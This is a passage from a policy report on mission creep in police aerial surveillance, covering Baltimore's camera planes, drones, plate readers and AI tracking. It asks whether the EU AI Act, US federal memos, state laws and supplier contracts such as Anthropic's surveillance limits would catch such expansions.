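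So the system was good at giving a detective a shortlist but poor at picking people out of a crowd. Suppose police film 5,000 people at a march, and 10 of them are on a wanted list. At the second set of rates, the software would find five or six of the 10 and also flag about 50 people who aren't on the list, so only about one alert in ten would be right. Police databases are also much larger than 880 people, which creates more chances for a false match.

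The technology is improving fast. In a test that is already a year and a half old, FarSight's new version had a miss rate of 44.9%, down from 79.2% for the previous version. A policy that relies on the technology working poorly will not protect people for long.

### Labor as a limit

Baltimore's figures show how much labor used to restrain tracking. Following someone through one hour of imagery took at least two hours of an analyst's time. Suppose 20 analysts each worked eight hours a day. They could follow at most

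20 × 8 / 2 = 80 hours of movement a day.

Baltimore has about 585,000 residents. If each spent one daylight hour outdoors, the analysts could have followed about one of every 7,300 hours of movement. Following everyone would have taken about 146,000 analysts, a quarter of the population. The planes photographed most people who went outside, but the analysts could have followed only a few of them, whatever the contract allowed.

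The labor limit never stopped a request in Baltimore, but the police were also slow to ask. Friedman and colleagues found that PSS received no request for about half of the listed crimes in the first three months. Limited labor ruled out uses that nobody would have proposed with 20 analysts, such as following every visitor to every suspect's house.

Now suppose software does the following. The estimate needs some assumptions:

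1. The software works as fast on Baltimore's images as FarSight's detector did on ordinary video. That was about 50 frames a second, at 1.4 million pixels each, on one GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI software).
2. Each image covers 32 square miles at 1.45 square feet per pixel, which makes about 615 million pixels, or some 450 of those frames. The plane takes one image a second.
3. Renting a GPU costs $2 an hour.

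About nine GPUs could then keep up with one plane, for $18 per flight hour. At analyst wages of $12 to $17 an hour, following one person for one hour cost PSS at least $24 to $34. The software would detect everyone outdoors across 32 square miles for less than PSS paid to have an analyst follow one of them.

The first assumption is the weakest, because a person in Baltimore's images covered only one to a few pixels, and linking thousands of these dots from one second to the next takes more computing than finding them. But even at ten times the estimated cost, tracking everyone would cost $180 an hour.

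Errors would then be the main limit. Suppose the software has a 1% chance each minute of switching from one dot to another, such as when two people pass on a sidewalk. After an hour, about 55% of tracks (0.99^60) would still be on the right person. At 5% per minute, fewer than 5% would be. Such tracks would be too unreliable to justify an arrest, and a wrong one could lead police to an uninvolved person.

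Police could still let the software follow everyone, search the resulting tracks for anything interesting, and have analysts check only the ones they found. Street cameras and plate readers would also correct the software whenever a car passed a camera or reader.

Baltimore's analysts watched the mother's house for two days. If detectives had wanted to know where every visitor over the past 45 days had come from, and the house had ten visitors a day who each took an hour to track, the work would have taken 450 analyst hours. That is nearly three days of work for the whole staff, and someone would have had to justify it. With stored tracks, a detective could get the same information in a single search, just out of curiosity.

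Judge Wilkinson's dissent in the Baltimore case relied partly on how laborious the tracking was. Under these assumptions, that argument would no longer hold. Deletion rules could also fail, because a rule that covers images doesn't necessarily cover the tracks software has made from them. Those tracks take up so little space that nobody would need to delete them to free up storage.

AI makes less difference to drones that answer 911 calls, because each films only one place at a time. For these drones, software mostly saves the pilot's time. A pilot who can fly four drones at once can cover four calls, which will increase the number of flights and may make police more willing to send a drone to a noise complaint.

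### New functions by software update

Police departments used to get new abilities by buying new equipment, which left a purchase record. In October 2025, Flock added vehicle following, plate reading, phone launches and multi-drone flight for its drone customers through a software release.

A city council might approve camera drones for emergencies, and an update could later let those drones check license plates. The drones would look the same to residents, and the council would have no new purchase to vote on. EFF suspects that some officials who approve a Flock drone don't realize they may also be approving a flying license plate reader.

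Other updates have changed equipment less dramatically:

- Skydio's software for remote pilots gained a tool in May 2026 that keeps the camera focused on a chosen spot, partly for plate recognition, according to Skydio (2026). Another release improved the zoom camera in dim light, which Skydio says helps pilots make out the characters on a plate.
- The May release also lets pilots launch a saved route from the map they use for emergency calls, and Skydio gives "proactive patrols" as an example. Philadelphia's directive bans routine patrol, and the city flies Skydio drones, so the ban there probably depends on pilots choosing not to use the feature.
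- On May 7, 2026, Motorola Solutions began rolling out new software to all of its roadside plate readers of one model. They can now record vehicles whose plates are missing or unreadable, with color, make and model. Police have good reason to want this, since car thieves remove plates, but a city that approved a plate reader now has a camera that records cars without plates as well.

The police still make some of these decisions. Skydio updates its cloud software automatically, but an administrator has to start drone updates, and Redondo Beach's plan to switch on plate reading implies that departments can leave it off. A council could therefore require a vote before the department turns on any function that records or identifies people. The makers publish dated release notes, so checking what has been added wouldn't take long.

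Whether an update amounts to mission creep depends on the wording of the approval. If a council approved "drones with cameras", adding plate reading breaks no rule. If it listed the drones' capabilities, as Baltimore's auditors recommended, turning on plate reading without asking the council is an unapproved expansion.

A company can also use one update to offer a new function to all its customers, which could mean 200 departments in a day. In Baltimore and Sonoma County, by contrast, a local official had to decide on each expansion.

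### Drones joined to plate readers

Companies also sell platforms that connect drones to a department's other systems. Skydio says its drone software connects to more than 25 such systems, including dispatch, body cameras and gunshot detectors. According to Skydio, Omaha's police have linked gunshot alerts to nine drone docks. *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (Lawrence, 2026) describes how San Francisco's police connect drones, plate readers and their real-time center.

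When a roadside plate reader finds a car on a list of wanted vehicles, an alert appears at police headquarters, and an analyst there can send a drone to the camera's location. The drone finds the car, follows it and confirms the plate, and the result goes back into the same system. A police lieutenant in Dunwoody, Georgia, quoted by Flock Safety, said an analyst there can do this within seconds from one piece of software. In Baltimore's 2020 pilot, analysts were always at least a few hours behind the car.

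A drone flight can now start with a computer's alert instead of a call from somebody who needs help. Most policies allow this, but it conflicts with many departments' promise that drones fly only to calls for service. The flight Chula Vista logged as "LPR" (license plate reader) was probably of this kind.

Plate readers make mistakes, and EFF notes that police have stopped the wrong drivers because of them. Drones could prevent some of these stops, because a pilot can check the plate and the car before any officer draws a gun. But they could also lead police to follow more innocent drivers, since officers may now send a drone to check false alerts they once had no time to pursue.

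Police have also shared plate data more widely than drone video so far. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that local police had searched Flock's national network of plate readers for immigration enforcement, sometimes as a favor to federal agents. EFF wrote that such networks often give police in other states and federal agencies, including ICE, access to plate data. For many of the towns whose cameras were searched, this was mission creep through shared data, because a town that put up cameras to find stolen cars had not decided to help with deportations.

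The 404 Media report was about roadside cameras. But if a drone's plate readings enter the same network, an officer in another state could learn from a flight to a burglary alarm where someone's car was parked that evening, while the town's log would list the flight only as a burglary call.

### Limits that software can enforce

Supporters of these systems reasonably argue that software can hold police to the rules more reliably than a written policy can, because an officer who forgets or ignores a rule still can't zoom in on detail that the system never recorded.

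Police and companies have a fair number of tools for limiting surveillance. Skydio lets administrators set a date after which stored video is automatically deleted and draw zones that its drones must stay out of, which a city could use to protect a clinic or a mosque. Motorola Solutions lets agencies restrict the reasons officers may enter for a license plate search to a fixed list. Flock told TechSpot that its drones fly only to calls for service and that every flight is logged, auditable and shown on a public dashboard.

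Few of these have had an outside check. The examples below are the ones where somebody other than the police or the company looked.

| Limit | Where | What the outside check found |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on image resolution | Baltimore, 2020 | It worked. Analysts could not identify anyone from the aerial images alone |
| Automatic blurring of people | Paris, 2020 | The court rejected it, because clear images existed before the blurring |
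| Deletion after 45 days | Baltimore, 2020 | It failed. The software could not reliably save part of an image, and the police suspended deletion |
| Logs of analysts' actions | Baltimore, 2020 | PSS checked them itself on weekdays and blamed irregularities on faulty software, keycards and procedures. The outside review was unfinished |

Baltimore's resolution cap is the supporters' strongest example, because Persistent Surveillance Systems built it into the photographs and analysts could not get around it. Police still identified people with the help of street cameras.

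The logs could show only whether an analyst had looked outside the area the police had asked about, so an analyst who watched the mother's house at their request would have passed the check.

Most limits of this kind are also settings, controlled by the department they are meant to restrict. For example, Skydio's route planner can keep drones within the FAA's altitude limits, but an administrator can switch this off if the department has its own permission to exceed them. There are good reasons for such a switch, but it means an overseer needs to know who changed which settings and when.

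In August 2026 Skydio (2026) introduced a log of such changes. It keeps entries for only 90 days unless the department exports them, so without exports an annual audit would miss about nine months of the year. The same release added a weekly warning to administrators about live video links that have been open for more than three days without a PIN. It came a month after San Francisco's leak became public.

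Making officers choose the reason for a search from a fixed list helps somewhat. If the department leaves "immigration" off the list, an officer looking for someone to deport can't enter it, but can still pick "stolen vehicle". Someone has to check the reason against a case file to catch this, as with Minnesota's flight codes.

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said most customers publish their logs and flight patterns. He also acknowledged that there is "zero federal regulation outside of air safety" and very little at the state level, according to TechSpot. A department that doesn't want to publish these records can therefore usually choose not to.

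By reducing the work of checking records and video, AI could help overseers as much as the police. Chula Vista's log has more than 24,000 flights, too many for a reporter to check by hand, but software could compare each one with dispatch records and list those that don't match. The city once argued that blurring 92 hours of drone video would take an employee 229 workdays. A detector as fast as FarSight's could find the people in that footage in about 55 hours on one GPU, if the video runs at 30 frames a second. Someone would still have to look for the faces it missed, and the city would have to release the video.

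## Whether AI rules would have caught these expansions

A complete log is useful only if an overseer has a rule to compare it with. City ordinances and state drone laws provide such rules for aircraft, and governments have recently adopted rules for AI as well. Four of the expansions already described make a reasonable test of the AI rules:

- Baltimore's supplemental requests, in which analysts tracked people and cars that had not been at a crime scene
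- Baltimore's practice of keeping a whole day's images whenever the police asked about one crime
- the move of police drones from emergencies to routine calls such as noise complaints
- the US border agency's loans of its Predator drones to sheriffs and other agencies

This test is partly hypothetical. Baltimore is not in Europe, so the EU's rules would matter only if the same program had run in a city such as Lyon. AI rules also apply only to AI, and Baltimore's analysts did their tracking by hand. The EU defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and a person clicking on a dot doesn't fit that definition. As they happened, all four expansions would probably have fallen outside every AI rule. It is more useful to ask how the rules would apply if a police force did the same things with software that follows people, ranks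 calls or launches drones.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act bans a short list of practices, puts heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and imposes few duties on most other software. The bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The new date for police systems is December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review.

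Under the amended text, published as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), high-risk systems that public authorities already have by that date have until August 2, 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly before then. Baltimore's whole pilot lasted six months, so a similar program could start, expand and end before the duties applied to it.

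Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as making intended purpose the only factor for police systems and other listed uses.

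Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose therefore depends on what the seller wrote, not on what a council or legislature approved. For example, Skydio promotes its software for patrols, so patrol would probably fall within the intended purpose even in Philadelphia, where the police directive bans it.

Under the Act, a police force that changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, such as managing risks and documenting how the system works. The same happens if the force makes a "substantial modification" to a system that is already high-risk, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The original provider must then share technical information with the force, unless it had clearly said that customers may not turn its product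 into a high-risk system.

Putting the burden on whoever expanded the use is sensible, but the rule has gaps. A substantial modification requires a change to the system itself, so it doesn't cover officers who point the same software at a relative's house instead of a crime scene. An update that adds a function need not count either, if the provider planned for it in its first assessment. And for most police systems the provider assesses its own compliance, so even a force that triggered the rule would not need an outsider's permission.

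**Face recognition.** The strictest limits concern identifying people by their faces or bodies. Police may not do this live in public places except for three purposes:

1. searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
2. preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
3. finding suspects in 16 listed types of crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

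Even then, national law must allow it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete all the data and results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for.

The rules for recorded video are looser and are among the postponed duties. Police looking for a known suspect need approval within 48 hours, but they don't need it to first identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. Every search of recorded video must be linked to a crime, a threat or a missing person. Police must note every use in the case file and report their use to regulators each year.

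Before first using most kinds of high-risk AI system, a public body must assess the system's effect on people's rights. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, and which groups of people the use is likely to affect. The body must send the results to a regulator and update the assessment when any of these details change.

This comes closest to a general rule against mission creep, because a force that starts tracking a new group of people has to revise its assessment. But the regulator doesn't have to approve the assessment, and the Act doesn't clearly require the force to submit the revised version. The public may never see it either, since police register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

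### Which police drones count as high-risk

Most of these duties depend on the high-risk label, and much drone software would not get it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May. They are not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final version. The Commission's help pages for the Act list examples, and AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* puts several familiar tools outside the high-risk category:

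- software on a drone that looks for weapons, armed people or hazards at a reported crime scene
- license plate readers that look for particular vehicles
- software that spots unusual movements, such as running or a fighting stance, without identifying anyone
- gunshot detectors

The page concedes that someone could later use plate data to reconstruct people's travel patterns. That is the worry about plate readers, and the Commission seems to think other laws should deal with it.

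Software that picks out possible suspects from witness descriptions and other personal data is high-risk. Software that ranks emergency calls by urgency or triggers the dispatch of responders is also high-risk, according to a page from the AI Act Service Desk, but software that only transcribes a caller's words is not.

### American federal and state rules

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. The closest it has for government is a pair of memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both to a decade of advocacy. The Biden administration issued the first memo, and the Trump administration replaced it in 2025 with one that kept much of its structure.

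OMB's current memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI and publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and examples include certain law enforcement activities. The practices include testing before deployment (ML Strategies, 2025). Contracts must also let agencies monitor a system regularly, according to the law firm Hunton.

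The memo applies only to federal agencies, so it does not bind city police departments or state highway patrols. It also excludes national security systems.

State laws on police AI mostly deal with single tools. Since January 2026, for example, California police have had to disclose when AI helped write a report. Face recognition has the most rules. Minnesota police need a warrant to use it with a drone, and a 2024 Maryland law limits its use to investigating listed crimes.

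Washington state's 2020 law on face recognition deals with mission creep most directly. An agency there must publish a report on what it will use the technology for, and must consult the public again before using it for a purpose the report doesn't mention. The law covers only face recognition, but a similar rule for all AI used by police would cover many of the expansions described in this report.

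The Policing Project, whose lawyers audited Baltimore's planes, has written two model bills on police technology and databases. Its *Surveillance* page lists both as working drafts.

### Limits in suppliers' contracts

AI companies sometimes restrict what governments may do with their products. The biggest dispute over such a limit was between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense).

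Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to add "any lawful use" wording to its AI contracts. In late February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording, and it refused. In March the department declared the use of Claude in its systems a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

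Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. A judge in California ruled for the company in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still going on in November.

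Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, said decisions about the military belong to the president and the Pentagon, not a technology company. The government's argument is serious, since voters can at least replace a president.

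The reply is that a lot of surveillance is legal, so "any lawful use" allows much that people would object to. In a court brief supporting Anthropic, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) described how much data the department and other agencies already hold and the dangers of applying AI to it.

Whoever is right, the episode shows that a supplier can do little alone. MeriTalk noted that even the California ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to keep using Claude. In June, a Pentagon official had said the move to other systems was about two-thirds complete. Anthropic's limit kept its own product out of uses it opposed, but could not stop the department from buying another company's model without the limit.

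Suppliers also have trouble seeing what customers do. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry, but only after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls in bulk. Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians.

Companies also change their minds. Axon, the police equipment company, said in 2019 that it would not put face recognition in its body cameras, but in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that have it.

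### The four expansions under each rule

The table assumes that AI did the work and that all the EU's postponed duties apply.

| Expansion | EU AI Act | US federal guidance | State laws on police AI | Suppliers' limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking that did not start at a crime scene | Probably notice to a regulator; approval for some face searches | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Whole-day retention | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
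| Drones moving from emergencies to routine calls | Nothing if a person sends the drone; notice to a regulator if software does. Forbids live face recognition at most such calls | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Aircraft lent to another agency | Depends on the borrower: nothing for a sheriff, notice for a border agency | Notice, in a yearly inventory | Nothing | Possibly forbids bulk analysis of the video |

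**Tracking that did not start at a crime scene.** Software that follows dots across a city doesn't recognize faces or bodies, so the strictest EU rules don't apply to it. It may still count as profiling, which is high-risk when police do it in an investigation. EU law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates something personal about someone, such as their location or movements. A list of the places where a suspect's associates stopped seems to fit. Police lawyers could answer that the Commission leaves out plate readers, which also record movements.

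If the software is high-risk, the police must follow its instructions for use. That would have mattered in Baltimore only if the instructions had mentioned crime scenes, and the company that flew the planes would have written them. The police would also have had to revise their impact assessment, because visitors to a suspect's mother are a different group from people at a shooting. A regulator might therefore have received notice, but nobody would have had to approve the change, and residents might never have heard of it.

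The Act would have helped more at the next step. The police would probably have needed approval to identify a visitor by face, because this would be hard to justify as a first identification based on facts directly linked to the crime. But they could have avoided the approval question by looking up the visitor's license plate instead.

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance probably wouldn't cover a request to follow one car either. It might have covered the program as a whole, since the planes photographed everyone outdoors, but then it would have ruled out the approved tracking too. In 2020 the supplier did restrain the requests with a different kind of limit, a four-day cap.

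The U.S. federal memo does not apply to Baltimore's police. Maryland's face recognition law would have changed little, since it lets police use the technology to investigate serious crimes like murder, armed robbery and carjacking.

**Whole-day retention.** None of the AI rules limits how long police may keep video. The AI Act requires police to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but this rule covers records of what the system did, not the images. Separate EU law on police data, which the AI Act leaves in place, requires time limits for keeping personal data. A French regulator could probably have used that law alone to challenge an archive like Baltimore's.

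The Act does restrict what police may later do with an archive. They could not run face recognition on old footage without a link to a crime. They also could not collect faces from it indiscriminately to build a database, if the ban on doing so with security camera footage covers footage from aircraft. These limits help because the main danger in keeping the images was that someone would find a new use for them. But the limits would not stop police from tracing a car through the same archive, which needs no face recognition.

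**Drones moving from emergencies to routine calls.** If a dispatcher decides to send a drone to a loud party, the AI Act does not cover the flight, even if the drone steers itself. If software sorts the calls and launches drones, the Act classes that software as high-risk, and the police must state in their impact assessment how often they intend to use it. A European force whose flights multiplied as Chula Vista's did would have to update that figure. Oddly, this means the Act would catch growth in volume, which is not mission creep, about as readily as a new type of call.

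The Act would also forbid officers to use live face recognition to identify guests at the party, because noise isn't among the 16 listed types of crime. The drone may still film the guests.

California's AB 481 and New York's POST Act are not AI laws, but they are better at catching these expansions. AB 481 requires a vote by elected officials, and the POST Act requires public notice.

**Aircraft lent to another agency.** Whether the EU rules would catch a loan depends on the drone's original and new purposes. The Commission's draft, as quoted in GeoAI and the Law Newsletter, treats drones as high-risk if they flag people to prompt a response by border guards, but not if they find people for search and rescue without identifying them. If a border agency borrowed a police force's rescue drone to flag people for its guards, it would be changing the drone's purpose to a high-risk one. The agency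 would then take on the provider's duties and also have to do its own impact assessment.

The American loans mostly went the other way, out of the high-risk category. Using a drone for border surveillance is high-risk, but the Commission treats using the same drone to help a sheriff see whether three men on a farm have put down their rifles as ordinary scene assessment. The Act does not require anyone to be notified of the new use.

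The federal memo applies to Customs and Border Protection, so the agency would have to include an AI tool on its drones in its yearly inventory. That would have improved on the incomplete flight list it first gave EFF. But an inventory lists types of use, so it would show that the agency analyzes drone video with AI but not that it had done so for a particular sheriff. If a human operator interprets the video, the AI's output probably isn't the principal basis for a decision, and the memo's stricter practices wouldn't apply.

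A supplier's ban on mass surveillance might forbid a borrower from analyzing protest footage in bulk. But the supplier's contract is with the lender, and the supplier may not know there is a borrower.

### How far aircraft resemble software

These results apply to other AI only as far as police aircraft resemble it, and in some respects they don't. Police need the FAA's permission for many flights, and people can see, hear and track aircraft, as hobbyists did with the Predators over Los Angeles. But nobody outside the department would notice a search of stored video or a software update that adds a function.

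Visibility was a weaker protection than this suggests, because mission creep is a change in purpose, and seeing an aircraft didn't reveal its purpose. Baltimore's first planes flew for months before the public learned what they were doing, and nobody watching a drone over a Sonoma County farm could tell whether the inspector was looking for cannabis or an unpermitted cabin.

Software gives overseers a large advantage because it can record every query, along with who made it, when, and the stated reason. Such a log can show what an officer wanted to know, whereas a flight log shows where a drone went. 404 Media found the immigration searches of Flock's plate readers because officers had typed their reasons into the log.

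A complete log is also cheap to audit, because the size of the sample an auditor needs hardly depends on how long the log is. Suppose officers make 1% of their queries for an unapproved purpose. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%,

whether the log holds 100,000 queries or ten million. For the flights, an auditor would have to collect dispatch records, policies and video from each department first.

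Three things can spoil this advantage:

- **Missing records.** The AI Act's minimum of six months for logs is too short for a yearly audit, which could find half the year gone.
- **False reasons.** The auditor has to check each stated reason against a case file, so the 300 queries in the calculation above would mean 300 files.
- **Searches that nobody makes.** Software that follows everyone and raises an alert when it finds something does most of its work before any officer asks a question. A log of officers' queries would leave out that part, so the log has to include what the software did by itself.

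### Intelligence agencies and companies

A skeptic could accept all this and still argue that police drones are a poor guide to the AI surveillance that matters most. Police answer to local governments, which often approve programs in public, and reporters can request flight logs under public records laws. Intelligence agencies work in secret and already hold large amounts of data. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security, and the OMB memo excludes national security systems. Usually no outside body approves companies' purposes for surveillance. On this view, we can learn little about intelligence agencies or companies from a study of noise complaints in Chula Vista.

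The objection is right that nothing in the drone record shows how often an intelligence agency uses data beyond its approved purposes. Such agencies also have overseers that a city police department lacks, including congressional committees, inspectors general with security clearances, and in some cases a special court.

The best reply is that new uses of AI surveillance will probably be harder for outsiders to discover than new uses of police aircraft, because people can see aircraft but not software. Even with aircraft, Baltimore's residents learned about the supplemental requests only after the planes had stopped flying, and most people in Sonoma County learned about the zoning flights about six years after they began. This argument is about the chance of discovery and doesn't show that secret agencies misbehave more.

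A catch-all clause also works the same way in a military contract as in a police policy. "Any lawful use" is a wider version of the clause through which much of New York's drone program grew. Under it, no legal use of the AI could exceed the contract, so an auditor with every log would find no mission creep. Parnell's statement that the Pentagon doesn't want mass surveillance is like the Chula Vista spokesman's remark that drones fly only to high-priority calls. Both may be true, but neither is written into the contract or policy that governs use.

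The reply works less well for companies. In Europe, the AI Act requires a written purpose for their high-risk systems, and data protection law limits new uses of personal data, so a regulator has something to compare with practice. In the United States, a regulator often has only the company's own privacy policy, which the Federal Trade Commission can enforce. A company that promised nothing, much like Baltimore's police in 2016, has no approved purpose to exceed.
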